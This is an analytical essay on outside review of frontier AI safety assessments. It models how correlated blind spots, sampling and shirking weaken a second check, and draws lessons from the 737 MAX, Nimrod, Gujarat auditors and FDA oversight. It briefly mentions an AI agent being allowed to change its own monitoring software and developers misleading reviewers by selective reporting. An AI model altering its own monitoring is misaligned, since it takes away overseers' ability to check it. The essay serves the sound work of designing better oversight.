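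The most important question about a private reviewer under these schemes is who receives its findings. Under the EU Code, they go to a regulator that can act on them. Under Anthropic's draft, the most serious findings would go to Commerce within three days. Under the accord, findings go to the developer's own board, and the RAISE Act doesn't require the developer to send them to anyone. So under the accord and the RAISE Act, no regulator would have to be told what the reviewer found, however careful its work was.

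A second difficulty is that the developer usually hires the reviewer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". One remedy, which Anthropic has endorsed, is for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no developer pays its own evaluator.

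California has started by setting rules for evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. As first introduced, SB 813 also offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Newsom convened a group of experts, who were due to recommend in November whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

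The group's second question may be harder. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both could be right, depending on how the law is written. If the law required only a yearly audit, developers would have an incentive to buy the cheapest one available. If it also specified what the auditor must be able to see and required that the state receive the findings, a cheap audit would at least be easier to recognise.

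## How much does a second check add when it relies on the first?

The laws and bills above assume that two checks are more likely than one to catch a wrong assessment. This is usually true, but the gain varies, and a second check can even make things worse. A simple probability model shows how. All its numbers are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

Suppose developers' safety assessments contain 1,000 serious flaws. A serious flaw is an error big enough to make the conclusion wrong, such as a test that badly understates what a model can do. Careful developers miss 200 of the 1,000 flaws, or 20%. A reviewer who examined all 1,000 would miss 300, or 30%.

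### If the two layers make unrelated mistakes

The simplest assumption is that the flaws the developer missed are no harder for the reviewer than any others. She then misses 30% of the 200 that reach her, which leaves 60, or 6% of the original 1,000:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

On this assumption, a reviewer who is worse than the developer at finding flaws still removes 70% of the 200 that the developer missed. But those 200 are probably harder to find than average, because they got past people who knew the system well and were looking for mistakes.

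### Flaws that neither layer can see

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws cannot be detected from the evidence that both layers use. For example, the developer's safety team and the reviewer may both work from a test log with the wrong count. A flaw that both layers miss for the same reason is a shared blind spot.

For a fair comparison, each layer's overall record stays the same. The developer still misses 200 flaws, made up of the 100 invisible ones and 100 of the 900 visible ones. The reviewer would still miss 300, made up of the same 100 and 200 of the 900 visible ones, or two in nine. So of the 100 visible flaws that get past the developer, she misses about 22. With the 100 invisible ones, about 122 flaws get past both layers:

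0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.20 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.12

Twice as many flaws get through as before, although each layer is as good as it was. In a small real example, METR's March 2026 review repeated Anthropic's incorrect survey result.

If the reviewer read more carefully and caught every visible flaw, the 100 invisible ones would still get through. If she instead ran new tests that exposed half of the invisible flaws, and caught those at her usual rate of seven in nine, about 83 flaws would get through. In this example, some new evidence helps more than a perfect reading of the existing evidence. This is the main argument for re-testing, and for separate evidence such as the experiments METR ran for its cross-company report in May 2026.

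Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of coincident failures for NASA, where separately written programs fail on the same input. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. Even if the teams never spoke to each other, their programs would not necessarily fail independently.

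Eckhardt and Lee showed that two failures can coincide more often than independence would predict, even when neither affects the other, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. They compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under the other a 60% chance. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Independence would then predict two tails 25% of the time, but the true figure is 26% (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²).

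In general, the chance that two versions fail together is the product of their average failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The versions fail independently only if practically every input is equally hard. For a developer and a reviewer, who have different failure rates, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures how much the flaws that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the example above, the covariance is about 0.062, and adding it to the product of the failure rates, 0.06, gives the same 12%.

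The extra term can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it actually took seventeen. They made up the distribution of difficulty for this example because there was little data, and they called for experiments. John Knight and Nancy Leveson later ran one in which 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program. According to Ganssle, many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence for that problem.

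Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over teams drawn at random from one population. A particular pair can do better, for instance if each is weak where the other is strong. Their programs also decide by majority vote, whereas in a review one good objection may be enough. But their central point also applies to AI. Hiring a reviewer with no ties to the developer doesn't make her mistakes independent of the developer's, especially if both trained in the same small field and use the same tests.

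### What a second argument adds

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) applies similar reasoning to safety arguments with two "legs", each of which supports the same claim with its own evidence and assumptions. In the safety case for software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for instance, one leg relied on the quality of the process that produced the software and the other on direct examination of the finished product.

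An argument can fail because its evidence is too thin or because one of its assumptions is false. In the main numerical example, a single argument, or leg, has a 10% chance of resting on unsound assumptions. If its assumptions are sound, there is still a 10% chance that the claim is false. Under the deliberately pessimistic rule that unsound assumptions always mean a false claim, the total doubt is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.19, so one leg gives 81% confidence.

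If there is a 10% chance that the tests don't resemble real use, no amount of testing of the same kind can raise confidence above 90%. A second check can help, depending on how likely its assumptions are to fail together with those of the first. If that chance is 1%, as it would be if the failures were independent, confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If it is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, the second check adds nothing and confidence stays at 81%.

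These results are conservative because they include no extra confidence when both legs are sound. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence under independence would be 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic. They also find a large gain from combining different kinds of argument. When a statistical test supports a mathematical proof, and each has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, confidence reaches 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions fail independently.

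Their list of two-legged arguments includes one in which separate teams analyse the same evidence without communicating. A review of a developer's documents is similar, except that the reviewer usually reads the developer's conclusion first. The reviewer may interpret the evidence differently, but a false assumption about how it was collected affects both legs.

The model slightly understates how much reviewers who only read can add. For simplicity, Bloomfield and Littlewood ignore errors in reasoning from the evidence, which are the errors a careful reader is best placed to catch. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, working mostly from public documents, found a good deal wrong with its argument.

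In theory, two checks can provide more assurance than two independent ones if the second avoids the known weaknesses of the first, for example by using none of the developer's test sets. Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that the second check would then probably have to assume less, and so need more evidence to reach the same confidence. If developers taught reviewers all their methods, the reviews could become more reliable but also more like the developers' own assessments. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar tradeoff, where debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but also make the versions less diverse.

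Even a large community of independent experts can share a mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite work by Henrion and Fischhoff on physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements, despite peer review and repeated experiments.

### A reviewer who checks a sample

So far the reviewer has examined everything, which few reviewers have time to do. Suppose that an assessment makes 40 claims, that two of them are false, and that she picks eight at random to check in depth. The chance that she picks at least one false claim is one minus the chance that all eight come from the 38 true ones:

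1 − C(38, 8) ÷ C(40, 8) = 1 − (32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.36

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. So she has about a 36% chance of even looking at a false claim. She would have to check 12 claims to raise that chance above 50%, and 27, about two-thirds of the document, to reach 90%.

She also has to recognise the error when she sees it. If she spots 70% of the false claims that she checks, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 26%. Because she checks only a fifth of the claims, she would miss 86% of all flaws (1 − 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86). If the developer misses 20% of flaws, a review like hers can look thorough but lower the share that goes undetected only from 20% to about 17%, even without a shared blind spot.

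If each claim had a 95% chance of being true, one would expect two false claims in 40, so the assumption is not harsh. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a cyber misuse safety case that had only seven components. Being 95% confident in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component, assuming that the components were independent and the conclusion needed all of them. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%.

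A good reviewer focuses on the claims that look suspicious. If she can narrow the search to 16 claims and both false ones are among them, checking eight gives her a 77% chance of reaching at least one. But if she judges what is suspicious from the developer's own account, the worst errors may be in the claims that look most solid. It therefore makes sense to check some claims at random too. She should choose them after the developer has finished the document, so that it can't prepare only the claims she will check.

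### When each layer leaves work to the other

The developer and the reviewer may also change their behaviour because the other exists. A developer's staff might skip a tedious check because the reviewer will probably do it, while the reviewer assumes that a large company has already done the basics. If each then misses 50% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get through:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

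This is worse than the 20% the careful developer missed alone. With the earlier shared blind spot of 100 flaws in 1,000, the figure rises to about 28%.

In economics, Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) examines why people in a team might work less hard when others can see what the team produces but not each person's effort. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), set out the proof step by step.

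Suppose two partners split their income equally. An extra hour of work by either would bring in $100 and cost that partner $60 worth of effort, so the hour is worth working. But the partner who works it would receive only $50, so neither does. To make both willing to work, each would have to lose more than $60 when somebody skips an hour. Since nobody knows who skipped it, both must lose that much, for a total of more than $120. The skipped hour reduces their income by only $100, so no way of sharing the full income can do this. Holmstrom's theorem shows more generally that if a team divides everything it produces among its members, and pay depends only on the joint result, no sharing rule makes everyone choose the most efficient level of effort.

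A rule that sometimes withholds money can solve the problem. Each member might receive a bonus when the team reaches the efficient output and nothing when it falls short, with an owner outside the team keeping the rest. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that this rule doesn't generally work when members dislike risk.

Developers and reviewers fit this model only partly. After a serious failure, outsiders may struggle to tell which of the two was careless, and much of the harm falls on other people. But developers and reviewers don't share one income, and they produce separate documents. A reviewer who publishes her questions, tests and objections makes much of her effort visible, which removes one of the theorem's main conditions. The theorem shows that two people's effort falls short of the best level, but it gives no general figure for the gap and doesn't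 show that two people achieve less than one.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that rushing to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001 could make the sites less safe in three ways. An added guard might cause a common failure, for example by working for the attackers. Guards might leave the work to each other, which he called social shirking. Managers might feel safer and take more risks, which he called overcompensation. An AI company would be overcompensating if it released a riskier model because an outsider had reviewed it.

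*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A second guard still helps, because two guards who are each 60% effective and fail independently stop 84% of attacks. A third guard lowers this to 83%, and a fourth to 76%, barely better than one guard alone. With six guards, none is effective. Shirking therefore has to be severe before a second layer does net harm, but it can accumulate in schemes with more layers, such as the four in the White House Accord.

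Bunn doubted that guards become useless so quickly. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total protection rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. If the multiplier is 0.95, protection soon approaches 100%. He noted that no public data showed which version was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the problem and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common failures made the simulated system backfire, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made common failures worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a backfire.

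### When review makes the developer more careful

Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. They would be more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. A larger force could also put two people on any critical task, so that no single traitor could cause a disaster.

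A developer that expects scrutiny may likewise prepare more carefully. Its staff might repeat a doubtful test or follow up an engineer's objection because they don't want an outsider to find the problem first. If this cut the developer's miss rate from 20% to 10%, and the reviewer still missed 30% of the remaining flaws, only 3% of all flaws would go undetected. Even if the reviewer found nothing and the review looked like wasted money, the expectation of it would have halved the number of undetected flaws.

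The table shows the share of flaws that both layers miss, if their mistakes are independent.

| | Reviewer misses 30% | Reviewer misses 50% | Reviewer misses 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer more careful, misses 10% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Developer unchanged, misses 20% | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Developer somewhat relaxed, misses 35% | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| Developer very relaxed, misses 50% | 15% | 25% | 43% |

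When the reviewer checks only a small sample, as in the last column, the number of undetected flaws depends almost entirely on how the developer reacts. The number halves if the developer becomes more careful, but if the developer relaxes somewhat, it ends up higher than it would be with no reviewer.

Whether a developer prepares carefully for a review or relies on the reviewer to catch its mistakes probably depends on what happens when she finds a fault. The developer has good reason to prepare if a serious finding delays a release or becomes public. If it can quietly fix whatever she finds without further consequences, it may leave some of its own checking to her.

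Extra care by the developer can't reveal flaws that are invisible in the existing evidence. If 10% of flaws are invisible, a developer that catches every visible flaw still misses that 10%, and so does a regulator that reviews the same evidence. The developer has to collect new evidence to find those flaws, but a company that expects a review of its documents may just write better documents.

### What it would take to measure this

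Sagan and Bunn never settled their argument with data. In *Insider Threats*, a 2017 CISAC talk at Stanford, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work there was on the subject. AI assurance has a similar problem. Published reviews show some of the faults that reviewers found, but calculating a miss rate also requires knowing the total number of faults.

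Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by taking two catches and counting how many fish appear in both, and the same method could work for flaws. If the developer finds 800 flaws, the reviewer separately finds 700, and 560 are on both lists, the estimated total is 800 × 700 ÷ 560 = 1,000. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent. In the example with the shared blind spot, about 622 flaws would be on both lists, and the estimate would be 900, which omits the 100 flaws that neither layer could detect.

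Planted errors would work better. A third party could alter a copy of an assessment and its logs, for instance by changing thirty successes to twelve, and give it separately to the developer's internal reviewers and to outsiders. Because the third party knows every error, it can count those that both groups missed. The test would need many errors. If both groups missed 6 out of 100, the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, too wide a range to distinguish independent mistakes from the shared blind spot in the example. Planted errors may also differ from those developers make by accident.

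Bunn proposed something similar for guards, using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to undergo. He noted that guards know when a test is happening, so they are likely to shirk less than on an ordinary night. AI developers and reviewers who knew that someone had planted errors would also check more carefully than usual.

To measure whether expecting a review makes developers more or less careful, researchers would need to vary which assessments are reviewed. Developers could agree to have a random half of their assessments reviewed and be told which ones before writing them. An independent team would then search both halves equally hard for flaws in the versions written before any review. Fewer flaws in the half due for review would suggest that expecting it made developers more careful, and more flaws would suggest the opposite. An experiment with pollution auditors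 in Gujarat, India, has shown that a randomised study of assurance is possible, but frontier developers write so few major assessments that several developers would probably have to take part for years.

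## What do other industries show about reviewers who rely on the company?

Aviation, defence, pollution control and medicine have combined company assessments with outside review for decades. Long public inquiries into some of the failures explain why the outside review didn't work, in more detail than any published review of a frontier model. Boeing's 737 MAX and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 crashed after reviewers accepted assessments that missed a fatal danger. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the factories they audited stopped choosing and paying them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drug companies run their own trials but reanalyses the data itself.

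### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before an American manufacturer can sell it for passenger service. US law lets the agency delegate some of the testing and inspection to qualified private individuals, and its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme lets it delegate to whole companies. At Boeing, engineers design a system and produce evidence that it meets the FAA's rules. Other Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check some of that evidence and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the system complies. The FAA makes the remaining decisions and supervises the representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its ODA, while the FAA team supervising them had 45, including 24 engineers.

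A representative therefore reviews the developer's work while being paid by the developer. Regulators use this arrangement mainly because they don't have enough expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegation as common practice for most civil aviation authorities around the world. Twenty-eight specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine civil aviation authorities wrote the report with an independent chair.

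The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when the angle was normal.

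On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after MCAS activated four times, killing 157 people.

Boeing employees had noticed the main dangers years before. The table compares what they knew with what reached the FAA. Most of the table comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The delegation row and the last row come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), as reported by Insurance Journal (2020).

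| When | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | FAA guidance assumes four seconds; the committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training; a representative agrees | The committee found no evidence that the representative passed this on |
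| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agree to the removal without knowing about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation; colleagues discount them | The representative doesn't tell the FAA |
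| Late in certification | Boeing receives authority to give MCAS its final approval | The FAA, which had first reserved the right to review MCAS, delegates it |
| March 2017 | Boeing receives its certificate | The FAA certifies the plane |
| After the first crash | Boeing starts to redesign MCAS | Certification engineers review MCAS in detail for the first time |

### How the FAA missed it

With 24 engineers, the FAA office couldn't examine every system on an airliner, so it chose which ones to examine largely on the basis of what Boeing told it. The inspector general found that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" because Boeing had presented it as a modification of the previous model's speed trim system, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Boeing's staff had expected the description to have this effect. They warned in the minutes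 of their 2013 meeting that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

The FAA would have had trouble assessing MCAS even if it had read everything Boeing submitted. Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later adapted it for low speeds, where it needed to move the stabilizer further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments to reflect such changes, and that no document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. An engineer who read the documents carefully could therefore still have been assessing an earlier version of MCAS.

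Some of the people in charge at Boeing didn't understand the system either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign in 2016 but later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he hadn't known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on his engineers. A reviewer who interviewed only Teal might have received honest and reassuring answers.

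The authorized representatives were in a better position to warn the FAA. At least four knew about the slow response in the simulator, but none reported it. Boeing told the committee that it was not required to share the documents that recorded the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

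Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The committee doesn't show that this contract influenced any particular representative, but the representatives worked for a company with a strong reason to play down anything that might lead to more training.

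Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. The House committee's staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing, but the joint review's view was that the extent of delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the plane.

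The joint review seems closer to the truth, because the FAA also made mistakes in work it hadn't delegated. Its officials agreed to remove MCAS from the manual, and its offices shared information poorly. The House staff also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. If the FAA had cancelled all delegation without hiring more engineers, it would probably have had even less time for MCAS. Still, the late decision to delegate MCAS removed one occasion when an FAA engineer would have had to study it.

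A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Both organisations had defended the certification as compliant with the rules. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, compliance with every rule doesn't necessarily make a plane safe.

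By the time of the second crash, FAA engineers had finally examined MCAS. The agency had issued instructions to pilots in November 2018, and Boeing was working under FAA supervision to redesign the system by 12 April 2019. But the FAA let the planes keep flying, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about a month before the target date. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

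### What changed after the crashes

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until November 2020. It didn't want to rely only on Boeing's analysis of the new software, so it appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The agency's summary of its review (FAA, 2021) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event.

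Even then, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to a twenty-month investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff. Re-testing adds little independent evidence if the developer helps shape how the test subjects behave.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to fix several of the ways it had failed. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it inside a company, and supervisors are prohibited from interfering with their work. The law also restricts delegation of new safety-critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind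 them.

Two months later, Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee that had investigated the crashes, issued a statement urging the FAA to implement the law without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). The inspector general had just found that "much work remains", according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the audit's public page lists two as open. One of these concerns the rule for new technology on older designs, which had allowed the agency to assess the MAX mostly as a set of separate changes.

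The FAA also took back a smaller job from Boeing's representatives: certifying that each finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to resume certifying some of these planes, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production. The alternation also lets the FAA compare its own findings with Boeing's on nearly identical planes, which nobody can yet do for frontier models.

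### What Boeing's case means for AI reviewers

AI reviewers also depend on developers to tell them what is new. The EU Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models relies on the developer's own comparison, much as the FAA set its priorities based on Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an older system. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for a list of everything that changed since the last assessment and deciding herself which changes matter.

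Changes after the review create a similar risk. If a developer trains a model further after the outside tests, or gives it access to new tools, the reviewer may have approved a different version from the one people will use. The simulator tests and the representatives' questions also support talking to junior staff. Engineers and test pilots had the most useful information about MCAS, and most of it stayed with them.

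No AI law gives a developer's employees a role like that of Boeing's representatives. Embedded assessments instead place outside evaluators inside the developer. METR's staff at Anthropic don't depend on Anthropic for their salaries or promotions, so they should find it easier to pass on bad news than Boeing's representatives did. But unlike the FAA, METR can't refuse a certificate.

Aviation regulators also have advantages that AI reviewers lack. An airliner's approved design stays fixed until the manufacturer applies to change it. Rules and guidance set out what the manufacturer has to show, for instance that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. And regulators have decades of accidents to learn from. The FAA missed MCAS despite all this, which is a reason to expect AI reviewers to miss things too. But the FAA's process also helped produce aviation's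 safety record, which the joint review put at a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so it would be unfair to call the process worthless.

### The adviser who didn't read the reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) attributes the fire to fuel that most likely escaped during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from old design changes, including refuelling equipment that engineers added in 1982 for the Falklands War.

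BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design of the Nimrod aircraft, prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005. Two bodies nominally checked BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted the result.

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for more work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way when it presented the work in 2004.

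QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to that meeting, didn't read BAE's reports, and later supported the work anyway. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it too approved the safety case without checking it properly. The team could take comfort from QinetiQ's support, but QinetiQ had almost no basis for giving it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

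This is an extreme example of how checking can become lax when each layer leaves work to the other. It also shows how easily an independent adviser's name can make a weak assessment look stronger. Without QinetiQ's involvement, someone at the ministry might have felt more obliged to read the documents.

The ministry created a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the organisation that operates the equipment.

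The Nimrod's safety case resembles AI assurance more closely than Boeing's paperwork does, because several AI developers now write safety cases. Its failures would have been easy to detect, since a reader could have counted the open hazards in an afternoon. A reviewer of an AI safety case can likewise count its unfinished tests and untested assumptions. She should also publish what she read and how long she spent on it, as METR and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did, because readers can't tell from a bare statement of support whether she opened the document.

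The assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had always been safe has a counterpart in AI too. METR relied partly on months of uneventful public use when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. Such use can be good evidence about problems that would appear often. It is weaker for rare ones. If something goes well *n* times in a row under the same conditions, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*:

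(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 uneventful uses, a failure rate of one in a thousand would still be plausible. Conditions may also change, as they did when the RAF started refuelling Nimrods in the air, or as they do when a company gives an AI agent permission to change its own monitoring software.

Engineers who doubted the Nimrod safety case could open a panel and look at the duct next to the fuel pipes. Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model's dangerous abilities as directly, but a reviewer can copy a model and repeatedly try to make it fail without endangering a crew.

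### What happened when auditors stopped depending on factories

Neither crash shows how much the reviewers' behaviour depended on who employed them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides much better evidence.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer, so auditors had a reason to report readings just under the limit instead.

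The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. They kept the old system for about half, chosen at random. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

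To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also had the engineers repeat measurements at plants in the comparison group. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. An unusually large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't fully explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, where telling the truth no longer lost them business.

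The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could order a plant to close, and it tended to save severe penalties for plants far above the limit. Once auditors truthfully reported readings that high, the owners had a reason to cut emissions. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors more widely in 2015.

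Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they couldn't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Each may have mattered, or one may have caused most of the effect. The experiment therefore gives only partial support to the idea that AI developers should pay evaluators through a common fund. A fund might achieve little if the developer could still choose the evaluator, or if nobody repeated the evaluator's tests.

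Repeat measurements would be the easiest of these changes to copy. After an evaluator finishes, a second one could rerun a random 5% of her tests and publish any large differences. The first evaluator wouldn't know which tests would be rerun, so she would have to take care with all of them. The reruns would also cost far less than a second full review.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where many auditing firms could take the same readings. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they specialise. A biosecurity group would be a poor choice to examine how a company monitors its coding agents. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three groups qualified for a particular job, which would at least prevent developers from avoiding the strictest one.

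The Gujarat experiment also depended on the law setting a limit for each pollutant, and on readings that a second engineer with the same instrument could usually check. A second AI evaluator can check whether a model completed twelve of a hundred practice break-ins, but no law sets how many are too many, so two honest evaluators could look at the same logs and disagree about the risk. Better incentives can make evaluators report more truthfully, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Emissions in Gujarat also might not have fallen if the reports had gone only to the factories' own boards.

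### How the FDA checks a drug company's data

American drug approval relies heavily on the company. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, designs the trials, runs them or hires someone else to, and collects the results. The FDA doesn't normally run its own trials to decide on an application. Yet its review is much stronger than the FAA's review of MCAS or QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod.

The FDA gets involved before there are any results. A sponsor must submit its plans before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Before the large trials that usually decide whether a drug gets approved, the sponsor can also ask the FDA to agree in writing on how many patients to include, what to measure and how to analyse the results.

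Agreement in advance matters because a company that chooses its main result afterwards can nearly always find something encouraging. Suppose a useless drug has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, and each measure has a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance that at least one looks favourable is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reviewer who saw only the favourable measure could not know about the other 19. The fictional AI company with the break-in model could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it ran 20 sets of cyber tests and reported only the most reassuring one.

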